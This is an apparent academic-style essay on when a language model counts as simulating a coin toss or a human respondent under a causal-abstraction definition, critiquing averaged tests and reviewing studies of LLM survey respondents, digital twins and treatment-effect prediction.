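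They write that a uniform transformation excludes such pairs. But under their definition, a translation that sends everything to one state still seems to qualify, because a single context of the other model is enough to match it. A $\tau$-abstraction does exclude such pairs, because it requires every coarse state to be the translation of some detailed state.

Neither of these definitions solves the problem with the coin. If the language model can only answer "Heads" or "Tails", we can pair each combination of prompt and random number that leads to "Heads" with the heads-causing state, and every other combination with the tails-causing state. The two routes then agree in every context, so the observer's model is a $\tau$-abstraction of any language model that sometimes gives each answer, including the 90/10 one. It is even a constructive abstraction, because the only variable left to intervene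 on is the result, and replacing the language model's answer with "Heads" makes the result heads. The problem is therefore that the observer's model has only one endogenous variable, not that the definition of abstraction is too loose.

A model with more variables doesn't help if the observer still never intervenes. Xia and Bareinboim (2024), in *Neural Causal Abstractions*, describe an imaginary cancer drug that patients take in two doses. Wealthy patients are more likely to take both doses, and only wealthy patients benefit from them. Among patients who take both, 85.3 per cent recover, but if doctors made everybody take both, only 50 per cent would recover. A coarse model with one variable for treatment and one for recovery can match all the observed frequencies and still predict that 85.3 per cent would recover under compulsory treatment. Xia and Bareinboim show that, without further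 assumptions, a coarse model that matches the observed frequencies will almost never also match the effects of interventions.

This matters for Simmons's purposes because one of the note's background assumptions is that simulation requires causal consistency between the two systems. An observer can use the equation to check for that consistency only by intervening on something that has an effect.

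### Errors that cancel

Suppose a language model answers "Heads" with probability 0.9 after "flip a coin", 0.1 after "toss a coin" and 0.5 after "simulate a coin". The observer uses each prompt a third of the time, so the overall chance of heads is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.5) = 0.5$$

and the distance is 0. But anyone who sees the prompt can guess the result correctly 77 per cent of the time. If one of the housemates who toss for the trash writes the prompts and has noticed the pattern, the other should insist on a real coin.

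A language model with greedy sampling could always answer "Heads" to "flip a coin" and "Tails" to "toss a coin". An observer who picks between the two prompts at random sees a fair coin, but all of the randomness comes from the observer's choice of prompt.

Xia and Bareinboim's abstract invariance condition excludes cases like this. If the translation maps two detailed values to the same abstract value, their effects must also be the same after translation. In their simplified version of the cholesterol example, total cholesterol breaks the condition because it groups people with a 0.9 chance of heart disease (high LDL, low HDL) with people who have a 0.1 chance (low LDL, high HDL). Subtracting HDL from LDL works better in this case because it only groups people who have the same risk.

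The observer treats "flip a coin" and "toss a coin" as the same request, as with the two kinds of patient. Taken literally, the condition would require both prompts to produce the same answer for every random number. That is too strict, because whether the answers match would depend on the order in which the sampler lists its tokens. Requiring the same probabilities after both prompts seems sufficient.

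Errors can also cancel between interventions, as they did with the bulb and the battery. Suppose the observer places the coin on a table instead of tossing it, heads up in half the prompts and tails up in the rest. Each prompt describes the placement and asks which side is showing. The observer expects heads half the time overall.

| What the language model does | Heads when placed heads up | Heads when placed tails up | Distance after averaging | Largest distance for one placement |
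|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the placement | 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Ignores it | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reverses it | 0% | 100% | 0 | 1 |
| Mostly follows it | 90% | 20% | 0.05 | 0.2 |

The model that gets every placement wrong meets the exact condition, and the one that gets most of them right doesn't, because the condition doesn't depend on which reply followed which prompt. Shuffling all the replies among the prompts at random would leave the right side of the equation the same.

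Read literally, the left side of Simmons's definition leaves out interventions, and an uneven mix of placements then makes the problem worse. If the observer places the coin heads up in 80 per cent of the prompts, a language model that follows every placement fails with a distance of 0.3, while one that ignores the placements passes. Applying the interventions on both sides corrects this but doesn't change the table, where the left side is 0.5 either way.

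### Choosing the reading afterwards

The definition allows $\tau$ to be any function from outputs to states of the referent. Suppose a language model ignores the request for a coin toss and writes a different poem about the sea every time. An observer could collect 1,000 poems, list 500 as heads and the other 500 as tails, and get a distance of 0.

The poems do not all have to be different. If no reply has a probability above $p$, the replies can always be divided into two groups, each with a total probability within $p/2$ of a half. One way is to add replies to the heads group one at a time until its total reaches a half, then keep or remove the last one, whichever leaves the total closer to a half. If the most common reply makes up 1 per cent of the total, the distance from a fair coin is at most 0.005. The same method can group the poems to match dice or voters.

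Checking each placement separately doesn't prevent this. If the two placements never lead to the same poem, the observer can list every poem that followed "heads up" as heads and every poem that followed "tails up" as tails. The language model's output then seems to match the placement every time.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem in 1988, when he argued that every ordinary open physical system implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. For example, a machine might go through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is always changing slightly, so it is in four different physical states at four successive moments. If we define A as "the first or third of these states" and B as "the second or fourth", the rock has gone through the machine's states in the right order. If having a mind only requires implementing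 the right automaton, then rocks would seem to have minds. Putnam concluded that this view of the mind can't be right.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, argued that Putnam was wrong. One objection is that the states are unnatural, since they are arbitrary lists of alternatives. Another is that the rock doesn't satisfy the conditionals in the automaton's rules. Those rules cover what the automaton would do in any of its states, including states it never enters, but Putnam's definitions cover only what the rock actually did. On the account of implementation Chalmers developed in reply, few physical systems would implement any given complex automaton.

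The reply didn't end the debate. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop 2002) defended a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited period every open system implements the trace of an automaton, meaning the sequence of states it goes through on a particular run. The list of poems similarly fits one set of coin results and has no implications for the next poem. Simmons, citing Chalmers, states that implementation requires causal consistency, so a match with a trace shouldn't meet the note's standard either, whatever the right view about minds. Observers of a language model can also send another prompt and see what happens, which they can't do with a rock.

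New prompts would expose the list of poems, but they don't always expose a translation that does too much. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines claims that a neural network implements a particular algorithm internally. To test such a claim, researchers fit an alignment map, a reversible function that redescribes the network's internal activity so that separate parts of it correspond to the algorithm's variables. They run the network on one input, replace one of these parts with its value from another input, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm's would. Most researchers use only linear maps.

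Sutter and colleagues proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm fits every network that meets five assumptions:

- the possible inputs are countable, as texts are
- no layer of the network loses information about the input
- every layer has some state that leads to each possible output
- the parts of the network can be matched to the order of the algorithm's steps
- the network performs the task correctly

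Their experiments suggest that even the last assumption is often unnecessary. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to somebody, and has to name Juana as the recipient. Models with random weights can't do this, but with a flexible enough map they still matched the proposed algorithm in 100 per cent of test cases, none of which were used to fit the map. The largest model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible map fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to this fit only once the model was fully trained.

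Linear maps may miss information that a network stores in some other way, while unrestricted maps fit everything. This dilemma is only an analogy for Simmons's $\tau$, because the flexible map in these experiments translates a network's internal states, and the researchers decided in advance how to read the network's outputs.

But a flexible $\tau$ can also do the computation that the language model is supposed to do. Suppose the prompts describe a coin that starts on one side and turns over a certain number of times, and the language model only repeats the prompt. A $\tau$ that counts the turns and works out the final side gives the right result for any starting side and any number of turns, including those the observer has never tried. The causal model of the coin is then in $\tau$, and any program that copies its input would match the coin just as well as the language model does.

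### A match for each intervention

A stricter test starts with a better model of the coin. Simmons lists two placements as interventions on $S$. But $S$ is exogenous in the note, and Beckers and Halpern only allow interventions on endogenous variables. The solution is to add a new exogenous variable $U$, which is the state in which an ordinary toss would leave the coin, and make $S$ endogenous:

$$S = U, \qquad X = S.$$

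Each value of $U$ has probability 0.5. Placing the coin heads up replaces $S = U$ with $S$ = heads-causing, just as taping the switch in the hall replaced an equation. Strictly speaking, $\tau$ must now read both $S$ and $X$ from the reply. The observer can ask for both or compare only $X$, which is simpler and enough here.

The words of the prompt are also exogenous in Simmons's description of a language model. The same method works for them. Let the exogenous variables record what the observer would have typed, and let the prompt copy them unless somebody changes it. Changing the prompt is then an intervention on the language model, and every prompt corresponds to one of three interventions on the coin: do nothing and let it be tossed, place it heads up, or place it tails up. The test requires a match for each:

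$$\max_{i}\ d\Big(M_O(\Pr\nolimits_O,\, i),\ \tau_O\big(M_L(\Pr\nolimits_L^{\,i})\big)\Big) < \varepsilon.$$

Here $\Pr_L^{\,i}$ is the distribution of prompts and random numbers when the observer makes intervention $i$. The contexts keep their usual probabilities under every intervention. Otherwise, the test could repeat the mistake in the cancer drug example, where wealth influenced who took both doses.

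With total variation distance, this test is at least as strict as the averaged one. If the interventions don't depend on the context and apply on both sides, the distance between two averages is never greater than the largest distance between the paired distributions being averaged. In the table, only the model that follows the placement passes with a tolerance of 0.1.

The test still averages over different wordings of the same intervention. For the model that gives heads with probabilities of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.5, there are several ways to score the ordinary toss:

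| Score | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance between the average result and a fair coin | 0 |
| Average of the distances for the three wordings | 0.27 |
| Distance for the worst wording | 0.4 |

Beckers and colleagues' definition that includes an intervention distribution gives an error of 0.27, because it averages distances, so errors in opposite directions don't cancel. They also define a measure of how often the error reaches a given size. Applied to the three wordings, it would show that two are off by at least 0.3.

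Scoring by the worst wording is closest to the exact transformation of Rubenstein and colleagues, which would treat each prompt as a separate intervention. This method becomes unreasonable if the list of wordings has no limit, since "flip a coin and make it heads" is also a request for a coin toss. Beckers and colleagues favour averaging partly because people often don't know the details of how a coarse intervention comes about. That reason is weaker here because an observer who writes the prompts knows those details. The best compromise is probably to list the wordings people are likely to use, average the distances over them, and report the largest distance separately.

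A model that passes all three interventions could still stand for a newborn's sex instead of a coin toss, because a fertility clinic can influence the sex by selecting sperm, much as a hand can influence how the coin lands. To distinguish the two, the observer has to include a case where they behave differently. For example, two coin tosses are independent, but identical twins are almost always the same sex. Beckers and colleagues also recommend intervening on several variables at once, because some differences only appear in combination. A language model may know that a two-headed coin lands heads and that turning over a coin shows the other side, but still answer "Tails" when somebody turns over a two-headed coin.

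Testing the extra interventions doesn't have to take many replies. A correct model gives the same answer every time the coin is placed heads up, so 60 correct replies in a row give 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below 5 per cent. Ordinary tosses need far more replies, and the worst of many results will look bad by chance. With nine wordings, even a fair coin has a 37 per cent chance of falling outside the 95 per cent margin of error at least once.

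The observer should settle the mapping $\tau$ before the test and then use prompts that played no part in its design, preferably ones written by somebody else. This rules out the poem match, because a new poem isn't on the observer's list. If the observer assigns it to heads or tails at random, the distance is about 0.5 for each placement.

It doesn't deal with a $\tau$ that works out the answer itself. Sutter and colleagues describe an earlier debate about probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal states. Researchers tried to control for how much a probe could memorize, or to weigh its accuracy against its complexity, but they never agreed on a solution.

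The problem is easier for coin tosses, because a short list of accepted answers is usually enough. If $\tau$ needs information from the prompt, such as whether "1" means heads or tails, its input should include that code but not the placement. This is especially important if another language model reads the replies, since it may infer the answer from the placement instead of the reply.

The observer can also run the same test on a program that repeats the prompt, and on the real replies after shuffling them among the prompts. If either passes, the match is no evidence about the language model.

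### Observers who don't need the stricter test

Someone could object that the averaged condition is correct for an observer who varies the prompts. Suppose a program picks one of the three wordings at random and neither housemate sees which. They get heads half the time and can't predict the result, which is all they want from a coin. Simmons defines simulation relative to an observer, and the prompt distribution is part of the observer, so this counts as a success.

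*Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (Xia and Bareinboim, 2025) gives formal support for this view. It relaxes the abstract invariance condition, because people often have good reasons to group things that behave differently. In its example, two insurance companies sell the same two cheap plans. Claims succeed 90 per cent of the time under one plan and 10 per cent under the other. "Buy a cheap plan" then stands for a mixture of the two plans, in the proportions in which a company sells them. The first company sells four of the better plan for every one of the worse, so claims on its cheap plans succeed 74 per cent of the time. The second company has the opposite ratio, so its success rate is 26 per cent.

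"Ask for a coin toss" can stand for a mixture of wordings in the same way. But the insurance example also shows the limits of this defence. If the two companies are equally popular, a cheap plan pays out half of the time on average, but less often for customers of the second company. Similarly, a friend who always types "flip a coin" gets 90 per cent heads from the same language model that gives the housemates heads half of the time. The model simulates a coin for the housemates only as long as they keep the program that picks the wording, so that program should count as part of the simulator, like the coin-tossing program in rejection sampling.

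Observers who never plan to intervene have a similar defence. Xia and Bareinboim (2024) point out that a coarse model that matches only the observed frequencies can still be useful to someone who asks only about frequencies, so they define abstraction separately for each quantity of interest. By this definition, the observer in the note can fairly claim that the language model matches the frequencies of a fair coin, but has no evidence yet about what the model does when somebody places the coin by hand.

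Under some later frameworks, a mismatch counts as a failure whatever the probabilities are. *Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (Buchholz, Park and Schölkopf, 2024) uses a theory of causation that starts from probabilities and the effects of interventions instead of structural equations. Its distributional consistency condition requires the translated probabilities to agree when nobody intervenes. A separate condition, interventional consistency, requires the two routes to agree for every possible intervention on the variables that the translation covers, however rarely anyone makes it. Buchholz and colleagues present this as an answer to Beckers and Halpern's complaint that a convenient choice of probabilities can hide important differences. By this standard, a language model that ignores or reverses the placement fails under any mix of prompts.

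Buchholz and colleagues' framework doesn't apply directly to Simmons's observer, who translates coin states down into prompts and replies back up into coin states. They treat maps that combine variables separately from maps that split them, and doubt that a single definition could cover both. They also acknowledge that interventional consistency is hard to satisfy. Even their four-variable example of an abstraction works only because all the variables are normally distributed. A real language model is unlikely to satisfy interventional consistency exactly, so the per-intervention test needs a tolerance, and the observer may want a tighter one for some interventions than for others.

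## Judging claims that language models simulate people

A disagreement about whether language models simulate people prompted Simmons's September note. Simmons cites three papers from 2023 that treat language models as simulators of people. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) argues the opposite. Researchers on both sides, and those who later studied the same question, measured average errors, correlations and the share of experiments that replicated. None of them used causal abstractive simulation. To apply the definition to their results, we have to work out which causal model of a person the results imply, which prompts they cover and which distributions they compare.

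### A survey with two wordings

Suppose researchers want to know whether a question's wording affects support for a policy. They give wording A to a random half of a large sample and wording B to the other half. Support is 40 per cent under A and 55 per cent under B.

A causal model of a respondent needs two exogenous variables. $Z$ is the wording that the survey software picks, and $T$ is the respondent's type. In the simplest version, 40 per cent of people are supporters, 45 per cent are opponents and 15 per cent are persuadable, which means that they support the policy only under wording B. The endogenous variables are the wording the respondent sees, $W$, and the answer, $Y$, which is 1 for support:

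$$W = Z, \qquad Y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T = \text{supporter, or } T = \text{persuadable and } W = B \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Setting $W$ to A gives support of 0.40, and setting it to B gives 0.40 + 0.15 = 0.55. With each wording used half the time, overall support is 0.475.

Suppose a language model answers "support" 47.5 per cent of the time under either wording. If the observer compares only the pooled answers, the match is exact and the distance is 0. But the researchers ran the survey to measure the 15-point effect of the wording, and the wording has no effect on the model's answers.

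The per-intervention test detects the error only if the tolerance is small enough. The language model is off by 0.075 under each wording, so an observer with a tolerance of 0.1 would accept it. Errors of up to $\varepsilon$ under each wording can add up to an error of $2\varepsilon$ in the effect, which is the difference between the two wordings. To keep that error below 5 points, the observer needs a tolerance of 0.025 for each wording, or has to test the effect directly. If the level of support matters, testing only the effect isn't enough. A language model with 60 per cent support under A and 75 per cent under B gets the effect exactly right but overstates support by 20 points under both wordings.

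Researchers have compared language models with people in four main ways, and success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

| What researchers compare | In the survey example | What a match leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| All answers together | 47.5 per cent support | Who supports the policy, and whether the wording matters |
| Answers within a subgroup | Support among Republicans, say | Whether the wording matters |
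| Treatment effects | A rise of 15 points | The level of support |
| Individual answers | Whether a particular respondent supports it | What that respondent would have said to the other wording |

### Whole populations and subgroups

Two of the papers Simmons cites introduced methods that later work followed. Argyle and colleagues (2023) proposed the "silicon sample", according to Gui and Toubia (2023) in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*. This is a set of imaginary people whose demographics and political beliefs match those of a nationally representative sample. Aher and colleagues (2023) proposed "Turing experiments", in which a language model writes transcripts of many people taking part in an experiment. *Simulating Public Opinion* reports that Aher and colleagues ran four, in behavioural economics, psycholinguistics, social psychology and collective intelligence,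 and that larger models often reproduced human behaviour more faithfully. Aher and colleagues also warned that a model's training data may have included the classic experiments, so a match might be partly memory.

Recent results for whole populations are less encouraging. In *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested the idea for Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. They gave each member of a survey panel a "digital twin", a language model (Claude Opus 4.6) that answers as that person based on a profile. Pew's *Methodology* (2026) describes three surveys from January, March and April 2026, with 6,700, 3,398 and 4,981 panelists. The twins got the same kind of survey weights as real respondents. Smith and colleagues concluded that the twins estimate public opinion poorly and are especially error-prone for some groups, including Republicans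 and Black adults. In a companion chapter, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, they add that the twins exaggerate differences between demographic groups and make some answers look nearly universal.

A model can exaggerate the differences between groups and still get the total right, because its errors cancel, as in the coin example. If 30 per cent of Republicans and 70 per cent of Democrats support a policy, a model that gives 10 and 90 per cent is off by 20 points for each party. In a population with equal numbers of each, its total would still be correct, at 50 per cent.

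A model can also get a group's average right but miss its range of opinion. In 2023, the political scientist James Bisbee found that simulated answers matched the average views of Democrats and Republicans but not how much people within each party differ (reported in *Polling has an AI respondent problem*, Mother Jones, 2026). Suppose half of all Democrats rate a politician at 90 out of 100 and the other half at 50. A model that always answers 70 has the right average, but its total variation distance from the real distribution is 1.

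These failures may depend on which language model is used. *User Simulation via Language Models*, a dissertation from the University of California, Berkeley, attributes many reported failures to asking an assistant to play a part. It instead has a base model continue from a first-person life story that a base model wrote in a separate run. These simulated people matched opinion distributions from Pew's panel more closely than earlier methods did, including for under-represented groups. This fits the finding that base models are less biased at random choices, but the improvement doesn't mean that they would pass a test with a useful tolerance.

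Another approach is to train the model on people's answers. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. After training on part of this data, a 14-billion-parameter model came 26 per cent closer to the human distributions in studies that were not in its training data, and did 13 per cent better than GPT-4o. Because these distributions cover different experimental conditions, the benchmark resembles the per-intervention test more than an ordinary opinion poll does.

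### Treatment effects

The most impressive evidence for simulation concerns treatment effects. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2026) gathered 70 preregistered survey experiments on representative American samples, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate the participants in each condition and compared the simulated answers between conditions. The resulting effects correlated strongly with the real ones and were about as accurate as people's pooled forecasts. Memory can't explain this, because the correlation stayed high for studies that weren't public before GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier working paper by Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 on a slightly different set of effects.

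The simulated effects were also too large, by a factor of about two according to a commentary on the study by Steve Bickley of Queensland University of Technology. This kind of error doesn't lower the correlation, which would be 1 even if a model exactly doubled every effect. In the survey example, such a model might give 40 per cent support under A and 70 per cent under B, which is a distance of 0.15 under B.

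An observer who knows about the exaggeration can halve the estimates and get good forecasts. But this correction can't be part of the output mapping $\tau$ in the survey example, because $\tau$ classifies each reply separately as support or opposition, while an effect is a difference between two sets of replies. The halved figure is therefore a useful estimate derived from an inaccurate simulation.

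Interactions, where the effect of one factor depends on another, seem to be harder for language models to reproduce than main effects. *The AI interviewer* reports that Cui and colleagues reran 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4 and recovered 76 per cent of the main effects but only 47 per cent of the interactions. An observer who changes one factor at a time would miss many of these failures.

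Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested whether language models that give realistic answers also estimate treatment effects accurately. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages about climate change, or none. The experiment measured participants' belief in climate change, their support for climate policies and how much they did in a task designed to measure action. GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku then answered in place of each participant.

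On a scale from 0 to 100, the language models' answers were off by 24 to 26 points per person. Two regression models trained on human data were off by 23 to 24, so the language models looked almost as realistic. But the language models' errors in the average treatment effects were 8.7 to 9.4 points, compared with 4.3 to 4.4 for the regressions. Across countries, the correlation between the two kinds of error was only 0.10.

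Choosing the prompt that best matches individual people's answers could make the estimated treatment effect less accurate. Li and Ji added example answers from similar real people to the prompt, which gave all three models their smallest errors per person. But the error in the treatment effect rose for eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. Claude 3 Haiku's error for the action outcome rose from 8.4 points to 44.2. A team that could check only against untreated people's answers would have picked this prompt. These are small models, though, and current ones may do much better.

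### Particular people

Researchers can also use digital twins to test whether a model can predict what a particular person would say. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) summarizes one of the best-known attempts, in which Park and colleagues built twins from interviews and tested them on the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire. The twins scored 0.83, or 0.86 with survey answers added. These scores are normalized, meaning the share of answers the twin gets right is divided by the share the person repeats when asked again. On economic games, the score was 0.66.

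The other attempt, Twin-2K-500, used answers from 2,058 Americans to a long series of questionnaires, tests and experiments. Its twins gave the same answer as the person they modelled about 72 per cent of the time, or 0.88 after normalization, which implies that people repeated their own answers about 82 per cent of the time.

Both results need to be compared with a baseline, even though they sound close to the best possible. Park and colleagues' model scored 0.74 from demographics alone, so the interviews added less than the headline figure suggests. On many questions, most people give the same answer, so a model can do well by predicting that answer for everyone.

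The choice of correlation can hide the same problem. Suppose nearly everybody agrees that schools matter and disagrees that taxes are too low. A twin that gives these answers for everyone will correlate well with each person *across questions*, but not *across people*, because its answers don't vary from person to person. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) measured correlation across people, which matters more for predicting who will buy a product or vote for a candidate. Giving the twins detailed information about each person raised this correlation, but it was still only about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

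*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar result for personality tests. Models that read a person's writing often predicted scores close to the population average or to the model's own default. Their average error could be low because most people score near the average, but that is weak evidence that they can predict unusually high or low scores. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

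Simmons's definition is also hard to apply in practice when the referent is one person. An observer can't ask somebody the same question a thousand times and get independent answers, as they could with tosses of a coin. The observer's model of an individual therefore includes probabilities that nobody can measure directly. To work around this, researchers average over many questions or many people, but errors can then cancel again unless the researchers score each answer before averaging.

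### Thirty reworded scenarios

In 2023, Dillion and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's average ratings, which seemed to support simulation. Schröder and colleagues suspected that the ratings matched because the scenarios resembled text the model had seen in training. They changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in each of 30 scenarios to alter the meaning a lot while keeping the text nearly the same.

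Next, 374 Americans were randomly assigned to rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on people's responses in psychology experiments, rated both sets ten times. Both the people and the models were told that some words might look strange but were not errors.

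| Original scenario | Change | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescuing an injured kitten from a tree | A tree from an injured kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

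On the original scenarios, every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher. On the reworded scenarios, the correlations fell to between 0.46 and 0.64. People's average ratings changed by 2.20 points per scenario, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5, 1.18 for Llama and 1.25 for Centaur.

If we treat changing the words as an intervention on the scenario, the models fail the per-intervention test for any observer who expects people to notice what the words mean. GPT-4o-mini arguably fails on the original scenarios too, despite a correlation of 0.99. For the scenario in which a man stops his wife from leaving home, people's ratings average −3 with a standard deviation of 1.65, while the model's average −3.98 with a standard deviation of 0.04. The model ranks the scenarios much as people do on average, but it doesn't simulate a randomly chosen person, because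 it gives nearly the same extreme answer every time.

Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models do not simulate human psychology, that psychologists shouldn't use them as participants, and that any other use needs new validation against human data. The last recommendation seems right. The general conclusion goes further than the experiment, which covers four models, all well behind those of late 2026. They attribute the result to language models generalizing to similar wording rather than similar meaning, but acknowledge that larger models make fewer mistakes of this kind, for example with negation. A newer model might well distinguish "shaving" from "shaming". The experiment would be easy to repeat, and under Simmons's definition a newer model could pass without contradicting the earlier result, because it is a different simulator.

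The experiment is more damaging to a specific claim by Centaur's developers, that the model can predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment that natural language can express. One clear counterexample is enough to refute that claim. The evidence against Centaur is somewhat weaker than the evidence against the GPT models. Centaur rated the original and reworded scenarios more similarly than people did, but this difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. A separate analysis did find that people and Centaur responded significantly differently to the rewording.

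### Two observers of the same respondent

Simulation is relative to an observer, so both sides in some of these disputes can be right. One example is the language model that gives 47.5 per cent support under either wording. A pollster who always mixes the two wordings equally, and has no variable for wording, can correctly say that it simulates the public's answers, while an experimenter who wants to compare the wordings can correctly say that it doesn't.

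Two observers can also have incompatible beliefs about people and both count the same language model as a success. The first thinks that the survey respondents are 40 per cent supporters, 15 per cent persuadable and 45 per cent opponents, as before. The second thinks that wording B also puts some people off:

| Type of respondent | First observer | Second observer |
|---|---|---|
| Supports under both wordings | 40% | 30% |
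| Supports only under B | 15% | 25% |
| Supports only under A | 0% | 10% |
| Supports under neither | 45% | 35% |

Both observers expect 40 per cent support under A and 55 per cent under B, so a language model that produces these figures passes the per-intervention test for both. But the first believes that the wording changes 15 per cent of people's answers, and the second believes 35 per cent. At most one is right, and a survey that shows each person only one wording can't settle which. Asking the same people both questions some weeks apart would help, although their opinions may change in between and some may remember their first answer.

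A third observer wrongly expects 47.5 per cent under either wording. This observer would accept the language model that shows no wording effect, even on the per-intervention test, just as the observer who was wrong about the coin accepted a biased one.

How a given language model answers a given prompt is also a question of fact, and so is whether its success on some questions will extend to others. Dillion and colleagues were right that GPT-3.5 ranked their scenarios much as people did. But they also saw potential for language models to replace participants, which would require success on scenarios that people haven't rated yet. Schröder and colleagues disagree that models have this potential, and the choice of observer can't settle that disagreement.

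### When a prompt changes more than it should

In a human experiment, researchers can change one detail and leave everything else alone, because the participants already exist. A simulated participant exists only through the prompt, so changing one detail may change what the language model infers about all the others.

Gui and Toubia described a grocery product to GPT-4o-mini, varied its price from zero to twice the normal level, and asked the model to fill in details that the price should not affect. As the price rose, the model gave higher figures for what the customer had paid last time, the price of a competing product, and the number of days until the product expired. These guesses are sensible, because expensive goods tend to be in expensive shops, but they are unwanted in an experiment that is supposed to change only the price.

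To see how much damage this can do, suppose that half of all customers use an ordinary shop and half use an expensive one, and that they buy a product with the following probabilities.

| Price | Ordinary shop | Expensive shop | Average, half of the customers in each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 |
| $4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.50 |

Raising the price reduces sales in both shops, and by 25 percentage points on average. Now suppose a language model knows all of this but takes a price of $2 as a sign that there is a 90 per cent chance of the ordinary shop, and a price of $4 as a sign that there is a 90 per cent chance of the expensive one. It then gives a purchase probability of 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.63 at $2 and 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.66 at $4, so a higher price seems to increase sales. In symbols, with $z$ for the shop, the researcher wants

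$$\sum_z \Pr(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}, z)\,\Pr(z) \quad\text{but gets}\quad \sum_z \Pr(\text{buy} \mid \text{price}, z)\,\Pr(z \mid \text{price}).$$

Gui and Toubia found something similar for 40 real products. They asked 1,000 Americans and GPT-4o-mini about the same products and prices. As the price rose, the share of Americans willing to buy fell steadily, while GPT-4o-mini's share first rose and then fell.

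They trace the problem to ambiguous prompts. "The product is priced at $4" can mean that the price happens to be $4 or that somebody has set it to $4, and the right reply depends on which is meant. In Simmons's terms, the observer's prompt distribution maps an observation and an intervention to the same prompt. However capable the language model is, it can give only one distribution of replies to that prompt, so it can't be right about both.

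Putting more details into the prompt, so that the model can't infer them from the price, helps up to a point. Gui and Toubia started with 14 demographic variables and worked up to 30 by adding measures such as attitudes to risk and personality scores. The error fell at first and then rose again. When they stated the price of a competing product, simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if and only if it cost no more than the competitor, whereas real shoppers often don't check. Mentioning a detail makes the model treat it as important, so adding details to remove one error can introduce another.

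Gui and Toubia prefer to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt explains that the survey draws the price at random from a stated range and that the customer sees only one price. Human participants usually shouldn't know this, because it could change how they behave. With GPT-4o-mini, the revised prompt reduced the average error in the purchase probability from 0.532 to 0.397. Training on the human survey data reduced the error much further, to 0.134 with the original kind of prompt and 0.113 with the revised kind in both training and testing. The revised prompt was especially useful when the training data also included irrelevant online shopping records, giving an error of 0.120 instead of 0.233.

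This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of explaining the experiment, because the revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers. Some of the improvement may come from that change. Simmons's definition allows either role, since it requires only that the observer can read the reply as a purchase or a refusal. The average error is still very large, at 0.397, so the revised prompt is at best a partial remedy for an untrained model.

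The per-intervention test would detect a price change that also changes other things, if the observer knows how people respond to the price alone. Without human data, an observer can still follow Gui and Toubia's first experiment and ask the model to fill in details that the intervention should not affect. In the wording survey, these might be the respondent's party, age or home state. If these details differ between wordings A and B, the simulated groups differ in more than the wording.

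### Answers, reasons and forecasts

Some researchers think that even a match for every intervention would not be enough. *Position: Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* argues that simulated people should have beliefs that cause their answers and that change in a traceable way when circumstances change. In one of its examples, simulated rural residents, planners and low-income renters discuss flood insurance at a town meeting. They all settle on the same subsidy for vague reasons of "equity" and "resilience", and nobody mentions displacement or the tax burden. A city that relied on this simulation would see agreement even though real residents might be deeply divided.

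The position paper argues that human contradictions have causes, so a good simulation would reproduce how people arrive at contradictory views and when they give them up, rather than just contradict itself at random. It makes this argument in reply to the objection that people are often inconsistent and make up their reasons afterwards, so it is unfair to expect more from a simulation.

Simmons's definition can meet part of this demand. An observer can add beliefs to the causal model of the respondent, such as the belief that the policy will raise taxes, and ask the simulated respondent to state them along with its answer. The observer can then intervene on the belief by telling the simulated respondent that taxes won't rise, and check whether support for the policy changes as it does in people. This tests how stated beliefs relate to answers, but not whether the model arrives at its answers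 the way a person would.

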